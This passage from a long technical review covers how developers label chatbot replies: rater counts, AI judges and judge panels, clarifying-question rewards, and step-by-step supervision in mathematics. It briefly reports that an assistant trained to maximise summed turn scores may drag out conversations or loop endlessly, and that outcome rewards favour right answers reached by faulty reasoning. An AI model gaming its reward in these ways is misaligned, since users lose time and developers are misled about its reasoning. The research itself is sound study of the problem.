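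Published studies have reached different conclusions about how many raters to use. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), crowd workers checked descriptions of what single neurons in a network respond to. The paper reports that one or two raters per item gave the lowest expected error for most budgets. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) describes a similar choice in an evaluation of AI answers with citations. Judges checked only the first source cited for each sentence so that the organisers could cover more topics.

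By contrast, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulated raters to plan comparisons between two models. For a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item could make the result more reproducible than collecting fewer ratings on more items. The difference probably comes from what the ratings are for. Many ratings per item show how opinion divides on that item, while new items usually do more to make an estimated average precise.

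The best number of raters per item also rises when researchers account for raters' personal habits. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), doing so raised the number from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset, consistent with the increase in the last column of the table.

Developers must also decide how accurate each label should be. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared accurate labels at $1 each with less accurate ones at 10 cents, using them to train models on five tasks with right answers. Buying only the cheaper labels worked best for budgets up to $64, and buying only the accurate ones worked best above $1,024. At some budgets in between, a mixture was best. The thresholds will differ for preferences, but random errors should still matter most when labels are few, and a handful of perfect labels should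 still be too little to learn from.

### AI judges

AI judges cost far less than people, so developers use them to decide which labels people should check, or to replace people altogether. In *ACT as Human* (2025), a model labels every item and reviews its own labels, and people correct the ones it flags as doubtful. If the model is right on 85% of items, people would ideally need to check only the other 15%. But it misses some of its mistakes, which slightly reduced the performance of models trained on the data. A further 10% of human checking nearly closed the gap on four of six datasets. For preference labels, a model that favours long replies as much as the raters do is unlikely to flag a label that rewards length.

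Subasic and colleagues compared AI judgments with five human labels per turn, about 154,000 labels in all. The AI judge's yes/no answers matched the most common human answer 93% of the time when all five people agreed, 80% when three or four agreed, and about 76% when only two did. All five people agreed on roughly a quarter of the items. Most of these labels concern how closely a reply resembles the scriptwriter's, not which of two replies people prefer.

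The researchers take this as evidence that human disagreement marks difficult items. But the human answer is also a weaker standard on those items, because if only two people in five gave the winning answer, even a perfect judge would often fail to match it. A developer who wants to leave the easy items to AI also needs a way to identify them before paying five people to label each one.

AI judges weren't the best automatic measure in this study either. Their scores had a correlation of at most 0.40 with people's ratings of similar content, while a standard measure of similarity in meaning reached 0.58. A model trained to combine several measures reached 0.63, but only 0.23 and 0.32 on two other datasets, so a judge tuned to one set of human labels may not work on another.

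*AMULET* (Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues, 2025) tested AI judges on conversations with at least four user messages. The judge compared two candidates for the last reply twice, with the order swapped the second time. It was counted as right only if both times it picked the reply people had chosen. GPT-4o did this on 55.7% of Anthropic's helpfulness test data, compared with 25% expected from random guessing.

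Ramnath and colleagues then had the model describe what each turn was doing, such as asking a question or giving feedback, before it chose. If the two orders still produced different verdicts, the model compared the replies on twelve principles, such as relevance and giving enough information. With a final tie-break from a plain AI judge or a reward model, accuracy rose to between 64% and 67%. The best reward model did slightly better on its own, at 68.7%. On another dataset, Nectar, however, adding the analysis raised that reward model's accuracy from 77.7% to 83.1%.

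The human labels may be limiting these scores. Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers agreed with each other only about 63% of the time. Ramnath and colleagues found many pairs in which the replies were equally plausible or meant the same thing, and they recommend removing such pairs or letting people record a tie.

### Validating a judge on noisy labels

Checking an AI judge against human labels measures how well it imitates the labelers. Random mistakes in the labels make good and mediocre judges harder to tell apart. If errors are independent, an AI judge that is right 90% of the time will match 66% of single labels that are themselves right 70% of the time, and a judge that is right 80% of the time will match 62%. The ten-point difference in accuracy becomes a four-point difference in agreement, which takes many more labels to detect.

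Shared bias is worse because it can reverse the ranking of AI judges. In the earlier example, the better reply looks worse in a fifth of the pairs. A perfect AI judge would match the majority of five raters on only 79% of pairs. A judge that always picked the better-looking reply would be right on 80% of pairs but would match the majority on 92%. The developer would therefore choose the second judge, and adding more raters would widen its lead.

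*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using conversations with known faults. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations about the same documents, with a single flaw in one turn of one conversation in each pair. For instance, the assistant might contradict itself or forget an earlier instruction. A judge gets credit only if it identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and which of seven types of flaw that turn contains.

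Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first among the 21 models tested. The researchers used a Bradley–Terry model to place judges and pairs on one scale, so the published ratings imply how likely each judge is to succeed on a pair of typical difficulty. Claude Opus 4.7, in the middle of the ranking, has about a 98% chance when the assistant's flaw is making up an answer, but only 48% when the flaw is failing to ask a clarifying question. Some of the failures may come from naming the wrong type of flaw. Still, a judge that is weak on clarifying questions could easily undervalue the island assistant's first reply, which asked for dates and a budget.

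*RankJudge* also shows how much an AI judge's score can depend on which model wrote the conversations. GPT-5.5 came second on the pairs it had written. When Opus 4.7 wrote the pairs, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the order of the other 19 models hardly changed. Tang and colleagues also tried four new prompts for Opus 4.7, but none raised it to the level of the older Opus 4.6. They advise developers to switch judges instead of tuning prompts. This seems sensible, though they tried the new prompts on only one model.

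The format also mattered, since the ranking of the judges changed somewhat when they scored conversations from 1 to 10 instead of choosing between them (the two rankings had a correlation of 0.81).

Even planting flaws doesn't guarantee reliable labels. The researchers checked 120 pairs by hand and found 17 that were wrong or ambiguous, mostly among the hardest, so they dropped the hardest 5% of all pairs. The benchmark also measures only whether a judge can find a known flaw, and some flaws may bother users more than others.

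### Panels of AI judges

If one AI judge is unreliable, a developer might try nine. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, did this with models from seven families. They judged whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 items, each with 100 human labels. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.2 votes. The denominator has the same form as in the Spearman–Brown formula. There, a higher correlation between raters means that they detect more of the same differences between replies, but here it means that the judges make more of the same mistakes.

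The majority vote of Kohli's nine-judge panel was right 72% of the time, about as often as its best member. Kohli estimates that it would have been right 94% of the time if the judges had the same individual error patterns but made their errors independently. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The panel did no better on a test with pairs of replies, where its nine votes were worth 2.0 independent votes.

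Other panels show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.5 independent ones. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 models reproduced the spread of human answers about as accurately as two to four human labels per item would. They estimate that adding more models of the same kind would improve accuracy very little.

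Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, roughly twice as many as the AI panel. The comparison is biased in favor of people because the human majority defined the right answer, so a mistake that most people made could not count as an error.

AI judges can still save some human work if a developer uses a smaller set of human labels to correct the judges' bias. But Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that no such correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

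## Can people judge a turn before they see where it leads?

More raters and clearer instructions don't help when what makes a reply good or bad happens later in the conversation, where the annotator can't see it. People can usually judge a reply that completes the task, such as a corrected sentence, but they have more trouble when the benefit comes later. Clarifying questions are the best-studied case. An assistant that asks what the user meant hasn't answered the request yet, so its question can look like a waste of time next to a confident answer.

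### Value and advantage

Reinforcement learning has separate terms for how good a reply is now and how much it improves the rest of the conversation. Write $s$ for the conversation so far and $a$ for the assistant's next reply. The reward $r(s,a)$ is what the user gets from that reply straight away. The value $V(s)$ is the total reward the user can expect from this point on if the assistant carries on as usual. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total if the assistant first gives reply $a$ and then carries on as usual. The advantage of the reply is the difference:

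$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

A positive advantage means that the reply leaves the user better off than the assistant's usual behaviour would.

Suppose a visitor to a town with two museums asks whether the museum is open on Monday. Sixty percent of people who ask this mean the art museum, which is open, and 40% mean the railway museum, which is shut. The assistant can say "yes, from ten to five", which serves 60% of users. Or it can ask which museum they mean, which serves 90%, since the other 10% close the chat instead of replying. A useful answer scores 1, a useless one scores 0, and the bother of an extra turn subtracts 0.1.

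| Reply | Reward now | Expected total ($Q$) | Advantage if the assistant usually answers directly | Advantage if it usually asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, from ten to five" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.2 |
| "Which museum?" | −0.1 | 0.8 | +0.2 | 0 |

An annotator could be judging either quantity, and here the two favor different replies. If she chooses the reply that is more useful right now, she will pick the direct answer. If she thinks ahead, she has to guess how the user will respond and what the assistant will do with the response. She will still pick the direct answer if she expects the question to end well for fewer than 70% of users. She may also never notice that there are two museums. If she thinks only of the art museum, she will consider the direct answer correct and the question pointless.

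Even if annotators foresee perfectly where each turn leads, counting their votes can favor the turn that helps fewer people, because a vote from someone who saved a few seconds counts as much as one from someone who walked to a locked museum. Suppose 100 annotators, 60 thinking of the art museum and 40 of the railway museum, follow both versions to the end and vote for the one that left them better off. Asking gets 36 votes, all from railway visitors who got the right answer only because of the question. The direct answer gets the other 64. Of these voters, 54 learned what they needed either way and preferred to skip the extra turn, 6 learned it only from the direct answer, and 4 learned nothing either way but wasted less time. The direct answer wins, although it gives only 60 people what they needed and asking gives it to 90.

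The case for asking a clarifying question is weaker if users can easily correct a wrong guess. Misunderstood users who notice and say so get their answer one turn later, just as they would after a question. In this example, answering directly is the better policy if more than 56% of misunderstood users correct the assistant. Few would notice the mistake here, because "yes, from ten to five" doesn't show which museum the answer refers to. "The art museum is open" would show it, and naming both museums would be better still. But answering every interpretation is unwieldy when each one needs a page of code.

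### Do people's choices reflect reward or advantage?

The most direct evidence comes from a simple computer game. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) showed people pairs of short paths taken by a delivery van and asked which path they preferred. Most moves took away a point or two, reaching the destination added 50, and hitting a sheep took away 50. After removing participants who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

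If people care only about reward, they should prefer the path that collected more points. Knox and colleagues proposed that people respond instead to regret, which is how far a path falls short of the best possible behaviour. Regret is advantage with the sign reversed, measured against the best behaviour instead of the usual behaviour. It takes into account where the path leads. In one of their illustrations, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first has lost fewer points so far, but most people would rather be in the second.

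Regret predicted the choices modestly better than summed reward did. It typically gave the chosen path a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for a coin toss. Much of people's behaviour remained unexplained, but among pairs with the same difference in points, people tended to prefer the path that left the van better placed.

People therefore do take later events into account when they can see what is coming. These participants had learned the rules and driven the van themselves, and they could see the sheep on the map. They could also answer "can't tell", and the researchers excluded those answers. Someone reading half a conversation can't see what comes next, so she must rely on her own beliefs about it.

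Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, build those beliefs into the model of choice. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the formula, which for two replies $A$ and $B$ becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left[(r_A + \hat V_A) - (r_B + \hat V_B)\right]}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward so far and $\hat V$ is the further reward that the judge expects. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the judge's forecast added to each score. Two annotators who want the same thing for the user can therefore disagree because only one trusts the assistant to make good use of the user's answer. Marklund and Van Roy show that a learner can still work out people's goals, whatever their beliefs, if people choose this way. Whether annotators do so in chat is an open question.

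### Can the wording of the question change what people judge?

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the same delivery game to test whether developers can get forward-looking labels by asking for them. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

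Asking about immediate outcomes moved choices slightly towards summed reward, and asking about decision-making moved them slightly towards regret, but the second change wasn't statistically significant. With only nine people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. People's ordinary choices were also already closer to regret, which left less room for them to move in that direction.

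Training had a larger effect. Ten people who learned to calculate regret used it when judging paths in the same game. Another ten learned it and then moved to a new spaceship game, where their choices matched regret no better than those of untrained people. They also reported more difficulty concentrating than people who had learned to add up points. If estimating future consequences is tiring on a small grid, it is unlikely to be easier in a conversation.

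The researchers suggest deliberately collecting both kinds of label. In their example, people can agree that winning a lottery is better than losing, and also that buying the ticket was a bad decision. For an assistant, developers could ask annotators separately how useful the reply is now and whether it was the right next step, so that they would at least know which question an annotator had answered.

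### Why the difference matters in training

Standard training sets the discount factor, the weight on later rewards, to zero, so it picks the reply with the highest score at each turn and ignores the turns that follow. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that this is odd for a chatbot, whose conversations usually have several turns. But it makes sense if the labels express advantage measured against the best possible behaviour, because the score then already accounts for later turns and the assistant should choose the highest-scoring reply. If the labels express immediate reward, the same procedure would train the museum assistant never to ask questions.

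They offer this as a possible reason why RLHF works so well. The explanation is coherent, but they tested the mathematics on small grid worlds with computer-generated preferences, so their results don't show that chat annotators look ahead.

Adding up scores over a whole conversation to make the assistant more far-sighted can encourage it to drag the conversation out. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so every score could be 1 higher and still predict the same preferences. An assistant that maximises the sum would then gain an extra point for every turn it added.

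In their grid worlds, Knox and colleagues found that when the learned scores around a loop added up to more than zero, the highest-scoring plan was to keep circling and never finish. When every loop added up to less than zero, the highest-scoring plan was to finish, even in tasks where it was better to continue. This bias correctly predicted which of two training methods would do better in 73 of the 75 runs where they differed.

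### Feedback depends on what people are used to

People may also judge a reply against the assistant's earlier behaviour. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third, every dog took the same passable route, which avoided the forbidden squares but wasn't the shortest. People gave feedback on a scale from −50 (scolding and a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats).

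People gave the same first step average feedback of +9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been passable, and −10.8 if good. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles an action's advantage over the learner's current behaviour, and they designed the COACH training algorithm around this idea.

People's feedback didn't match the advantage exactly. A passable dog that stays passable has an advantage of zero, so people should have been neutral. Instead, they punished it at least as much as the good dog that had got worse. They may have been annoyed that it wasn't learning. Still, the switch from praise to punishment shows that a score for one action can depend heavily on what came before.

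Scores for an assistant's replies could therefore go out of date as the assistant improves. An annotator who has just read twenty bad guesses may welcome a clarifying question, but be less impressed once every conversation opens with one. In the museum example, the question's advantage over the usual reply falls from +0.2 to 0 when asking becomes normal. Having annotators choose between two replies avoids the problem, because the gap between them stays at 0.2.

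### Labelling a question after the user has answered it

A more direct solution is to let the conversation continue before anyone labels the reply. Zhang, Knox and Choi call the resulting labels double-turn preferences. In their example, a user asks who the highest-paid football player is. In May 2024, neither GPT-4 nor Gemini asked which sport the user meant. GPT-4 named Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, and Gemini named the American quarterback Joe Burrow.

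Their method compares several candidate replies, including clarifying questions and one direct answer. Each user answers each question according to what they had in mind, and the model then gives its final answer. A reply's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins, which discourages needless questions. In the museum example, asking would beat answering directly by 90% to 60%, because the method averages results instead of counting votes.

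People could do this labelling, but in the experiments a language model played the users and a program checked whether the final answers matched the expected ones. Human annotators had supplied those expected answers in existing datasets of search questions.

The researchers measured success with an F1 score from 0 to 100, which rises when a system finds the expected answers and falls when it gives wrong ones. The test set had 1,960 questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous.

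| Base model | Direct answer | Always asks, no preference training | Always asks, single-turn preferences | Always asks, double-turn preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 21.1 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 24.8 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 21.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the gain over single-turn preferences as 4% to 5%, though in their table it is 4.4 to 5.6 points. The gain is consistent across the three models. However, the single-turn preferences came from a ready-made reward model trained on AI feedback, so neither side of the comparison used human judgments of turns. The double-turn labels also drew on the expected answers, which the reward model lacked.

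The simulated users may also have been too helpful. Always asking a clarifying question raised Llama 2's score on unambiguous questions from 25.4 to 38.3, even though there was nothing to clarify. The simulator knew the expected answer, so its replies could contain hints that a real user who doesn't know the answer couldn't give. During testing, Zhang and colleagues rejected any reply that contained the answer, but subtler hints could still have gotten through.

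The scoring also favours asking a clarifying question, because a direct answer ends the conversation before a misunderstood user can correct it. The method also creates one simulated user for each distinct answer, however many people would want that answer. The railway museum would count for half the score even if only one visitor in fifty meant it.

An assistant that always asks would be tiresome, so the researchers also trained a model to decide when to ask. They report a 3% improvement over existing methods in accuracy, measured by whether the model answered directly when a direct answer would have been right. The result is much weaker when the decisions are judged against human labels of which questions were ambiguous. The Llama 2 version matched these labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a random choice and 59.0% for a rival method. The rival also did better with Gemma,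 but slightly worse with Llama 3.

These results are compatible, because a question is useful only if the model can use the reply. If it can't give the correct hours for the railway museum, asking which museum the user means has little point. But an annotator reading the question can't easily tell whether the model can use the reply, which is another reason to let the conversation continue before judging the question.

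### Looking further ahead

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, extend the idea to several future turns and to longer tasks, namely writing documents, coding and mathematics. They simulate how the conversation might continue after each candidate reply and score the result. For the assistant's reply $m_j$ at turn $j$, the multi-turn reward is

$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j \mid h_j, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[R^*(h_j, m_j, f \mid g)\right]$$

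where $h_j$ is the conversation before the reply, $g$ is the user's goal, and $f$ is a possible continuation. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_f$ means the average over continuations, and in practice the researchers used three for each reply. This is an estimate of $Q$ with a simulated user. The score for a conversation is

$$R^* \approx \text{task success} - \min(\lambda \times \text{tokens},\ 1) + \text{engagement}$$

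The task success score compares the final document, program or solution with a reference. The middle term penalises length, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). For coding and mathematics, $\lambda$ is 0.0005, so 1,000 tokens lower the score by half a point, and the penalty stops growing at 2,000 tokens. An AI judge scores engagement.

The researchers compared looking zero, one, two and three turns ahead on the writing task. Looking further ahead generally improved the documents and made the conversations more efficient and interactive. They chose two turns as a good compromise between quality and the computation required.

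One of their coding examples shows how an immediate judgment can go wrong. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words, without giving details. Reply A supplies code that also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words, which the user hadn't asked for. Reply B first asks how to split the text, how the function should handle errors and whether the necessary software is installed. An AI judge of helpfulness preferred A because it looked more complete. Both replies scored zero when the code was tested, because A's code was wrong and B didn't contain any yet. The multi-turn reward scored B much higher, especially when it covered the next two or three turns.

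In simulated tests, the trained model's task scores were on average 18.5% higher, in relative terms, than those of the best untrained baseline. In mathematics, for example, it solved 33 of 200 problems and the baseline solved 25, a difference that could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues also instructed the simulated users to be vague at first and to make little effort, which makes clarifying questions more valuable. Real users may behave this way, but part of the improvement comes from how the test was set up.

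The study with real people is therefore more convincing. 201 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk each wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of three anonymous assistants. The assistants were Llama 3.1 8B, the same model prompted to ask questions, and the trained model. Participants rated the interaction every three turns, then rated the document and the whole experience at the end.

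Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with plain Llama, and people spent 10.4% less time, a saving of about three minutes on an average conversation of 28 minutes. Between the sixth and ninth turns, ratings of plain Llama fell while ratings of the trained and prompted models rose. Prompting wasn't a good substitute for training, because the trained model was 15.6% faster and the prompted model asked too many unnecessary questions. One participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over."

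These participants judged conversations they had taken part in and documents they could read. They weren't asked to choose between two next replies, so the study doesn't show whether people can predict which reply will turn out better. It also can't isolate the effect of looking ahead, because the training rewarded brevity and engagement as well. The researchers tested looking ahead on its own only in simulation.

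The trained model also sometimes asked for clarification unnecessarily. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. But it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, compared with 96% for GPT-4o. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the trained model does better than GPT-4o only when at least 38% of questions are ambiguous.

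### Which turns need foresight?

People can judge many turns without forecasting the rest of the conversation. For example, a judge can compare two translations of a sentence without predicting what the user will say next. In the formula for choice, the forecasts cancel if the judge expects the conversation to go equally well after either reply. This clearly holds when both replies end the task. Knox and colleagues show that in that case reward and regret predict the same choice, as long as both paths began in the same place and chance plays no part.

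Judging whether a reply fits the conversation so far doesn't require foresight either. The annotators in the study by Lu and colleagues agreed almost perfectly on whether a remembered preference should guide an answer, and they already had all the information they needed to decide.

The four turns of the island conversation take different amounts of foresight to judge. An annotator can judge the last reply, a list of booking steps, without predicting what comes next, and can check the claim that the boat sails every day against a timetable. Judging the proposed island takes some foresight, because every later turn builds on it. So does judging the opening question about dates and budget, but the annotator chose it anyway, since anyone can see that you can't plan a trip without dates. Questions are hardest to judge when the request already seems complete, as it does to someone who knows of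 only one museum.

Foresight matters when a reply gathers information, commits the conversation to a plan, or does something hard to undo. A coding assistant's choice of database can look fine for many turns before it causes trouble. A tutor's hint may look less helpful than the full solution, even though the student learns more from it.

It is hard to say how common such turns are. Annotators marked more than half of the search questions in Zhang's data as ambiguous, but many of the ambiguities were trivial. For example, the accepted answers for the date of the first Soviet atomic test include both "29 August 1949" and "7:00 a.m.", and few users would want an assistant to ask which one they meant.

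No study from 2026 appears to have tested whether human annotators in chat can make these forecasts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that preferences over several turns aren't yet widely used in training. A useful experiment would have people choose between two replies, then show them several continuations of each and ask again. It would need several because a single continuation can mislead. In the museum example, comparing one continuation of each reply would make the direct answer look better 6% of the time, and 58% of the time the replies wouldn't differ in whether they led to the right answer.

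The experiment should also let people say that they can't judge. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend this option and advise developers to track how often annotators use it. If annotators used it often for clarifying questions and rarely for final answers, developers could pay for continuations only for the clarifying questions.

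## What does step-by-step supervision in mathematics show?

Mathematics is an easier place than conversation to test whether judging every step is worth the effort, because a problem has a definite answer and an expert can often point to the line where a solution goes wrong. The experiments suggest that step labels make a model's reasoning sounder and, with enough labels, its answers more accurate. But experts often disagree about which step is wrong, and conversation lacks several of the features that make step labels useful in mathematics.

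Suppose a model has to work out what fraction of a class has a dog, when 16 of the 64 children do.

| Step | Outcome label | Process label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The fraction is 16/64. | – | Correct |
| 2. Cancel the 6 on top and the 6 underneath, which leaves 1/4. | – | Wrong |
| 3. A quarter of the children have a dog. | Correct | – |

The model reaches the right answer by an invalid method. Cancelling digits in 36/64, for example, would give 3/4 instead of 9/16. Outcome supervision uses only the label on the final answer, so it rewards the model for cancelling digits. Process supervision marks step 2 as wrong. The labelling usually stops there, because it is often unclear what "correct" means for a step that builds on a mistake.

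Developers can train a reward model on either kind of label. With outcome labels, it learns to predict whether a solution will reach the right answer. With process labels, it learns to predict whether the steps so far are sound. Developers can then have a model write many solutions and keep the one the reward model scores highest.

### The first two comparisons

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared the two approaches on grade-school problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model. Annotators saw a reference solution and marked the first major mistake in the model's attempt. The researchers tested 91 candidate annotators on solutions with known mistakes and accepted 21. They later dropped the work of four who agreed with the other annotators less than 75% of the time. This left 1,560 solutions with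 9,856 step labels.

The remaining annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time (kappa 0.915), though this figure is slightly inflated because the researchers had used the same solutions to decide which annotators to drop. For solutions with the right final answer, annotators had the easier task of judging whether everything was correct. They agreed 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34. If both annotators found mistakes equally often, each found a mistake in about 11% of solutions, and the other also found one in only about 40% of those.

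Annotators know there is a mistake to find when the final answer is wrong, but when it is right, they have to decide whether an odd step counts as a mistake. In one example, the model wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and then reached the correct total.

| Training | How the researchers picked a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
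| Rewarding right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Rewarding right answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Rewarding only right answers produced nearly as many right answers as imitating human solutions did, but more of them came from faulty reasoning. The last two rows are the closest test of the annotators' labels, because only the reward model differs. The gap between them is tiny, and the error rates in the last column are based on just 200 solutions per model and judgments with a kappa of 0.34.

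Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason for the small gap. The outcome-trained reward model matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Recognising a bad step was apparently easier for the model to learn than working out the answer. The researchers warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer.

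*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, repeated the comparison with harder problems, a stronger model and about fifty times as many labelled solutions. Human labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. They had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions, and the researchers mixed more test questions into their work afterwards. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Most of the solutions reach a wrong answer but were rated highly by an earlier reward model, so the labels concentrate on mistakes that are hard to spot.

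GPT-4 solved 78.2% of 500 competition problems when the process-trained reward model chose among many candidate solutions. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, it got 72.9% right with that reward model and 63.8% with an outcome-trained one. However, the two reward models were trained on different solutions, and the outcome-trained one was trained on about ten times as many.

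Lightman and colleagues compared step and outcome labels directly by training smaller reward models on identical solutions and changing only the labels. Human labels would have cost too much, so the large process-trained reward model supplied the step labels. Models trained on step labels outperformed those trained on final-answer labels at every dataset size, from one solution per problem to 200. They also outperformed models trained on outcome labels from the same large model, which could mark a solution wrong even if its final answer was right, so knowing where the mistake was must have helped.

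This is good evidence that accurate step labels are valuable, but weaker evidence that human ones are. The labels came from a model, which probably applies its standards more consistently than a crowd of labellers does, and they may be easy for a smaller model of similar design to learn. Lightman and colleagues think their results differ from DeepMind's because of the amount of data. In their own experiments, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and step labels did better when both had the same amount of data.

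### Do experts agree on the first wrong step?

As models improve, their mistakes become harder to locate. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) hired people with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics to find the first wrong step in solutions by open models. The experts hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three experts judged each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and, if needed, a fifth, and discarded the solution if no three experts gave the same answer.

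| Problems | First three experts agreed, solutions with a mistake | First three agreed, solutions without one | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade school (GSM8K) | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| Competition (MATH) | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| Olympiad (OlympiadBench) | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Olympiad (Omni-MATH) | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

These figures leave out the discarded solutions, which were about 30% of the total. With those included, the first three experts agreed on only about 46% of solutions. ProcessBench's final labels are probably good, but a developer who used only one expert per solution would get much noisier labels.

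The last column implies that a label based on the final answer would reward faulty reasoning in half the solutions that reach the correct answer on the hardest problems. Part of the rise may occur because missing justifications count as mistakes, and hard problems need more justification.

*ProcessBench* also gives a reason to keep using human labels. A cheaper method is to let a model finish the solution many times from a given step and count how often it gets the right answer, but reward models trained on such labels did worse than one trained on PRM800K. The method can also give a bad step an excellent score. In the example of the class, after the model has cancelled the sixes and written 1/4, nearly every continuation will end correctly. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on automatically guessed step labels did very poorly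 on ProcessBench, and that the best one had learned from a large amount of process supervision.

The best recent evidence on expert agreement comes from physics. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), six annotators independently marked 18 solutions to very hard questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 85.9% on whether the solution contained a mistake. They agreed on the exact step only 43.4% of the time, or 64.3% if steps one apart counted as a match. The sample is small, but the pattern fits ProcessBench.

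In the main study, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 237 solutions. Of the 154 that reached the right answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step, not counting missing justifications. Physicists and a pair of AI models proposed labels separately, and the lead author had to settle 16 of those 24 cases. The reference labels therefore depend heavily on one person's judgment for the solutions where process supervision matters most.

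Knowing the answer can also distort the judgment of the steps. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight AI judges to look for mistakes in solutions, both with and without access to the correct answer. With access, the judges caught 30 percentage points more of the faulty solutions that reached a wrong answer, but no more of those that reached the right one. When the researchers told seven of the judges that a wrong conclusion was correct, the share of faulty solutions those judges flagged fell by 66 percentage points.

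People may be less easily swayed. But Uesato's annotators, Lightman's labellers and the ProcessBench experts could all see the correct answer, so some of their step labels may reflect whether the solution's final answer was right rather than whether the step was.

Agreement can be higher in other fields for reasons unrelated to expertise. In *MedPRMBench* (2026), two physicians agreed on 84.7% of labels for single steps of medical reasoning (kappa 0.691). They could see where a system had planted the mistakes they were reviewing, so they would have agreed perfectly if both had accepted the system's labels.

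### Are outcome labels harder to learn from?

Step labels are expensive, so it matters whether they provide information that a developer couldn't get from outcomes. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, step labels have only a limited advantage over outcomes.

Their method estimates the value of each step from the total scores of whole solutions. Suppose solutions have two steps, each good or bad. Solutions with two good steps score 1.0, those where only the first step is bad score 0.7, and those where only the second is bad score 0.6. If a total is the sum of its steps' rewards, a bad first step lowers the total by 0.3 and a bad second step lowers it by 0.4, although nobody labelled either step. A solution with two bad steps should then score 0.3.

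With real data, one looks for the step rewards whose sums fit the recorded totals best. Write $H$ for the number of steps, $n$ for the number of solutions with a recorded total, and $\pi$ for the model we want to evaluate. $J(\pi)$ is its true average total reward, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the average predicted from the fitted step rewards $\hat r$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\left|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)\right| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

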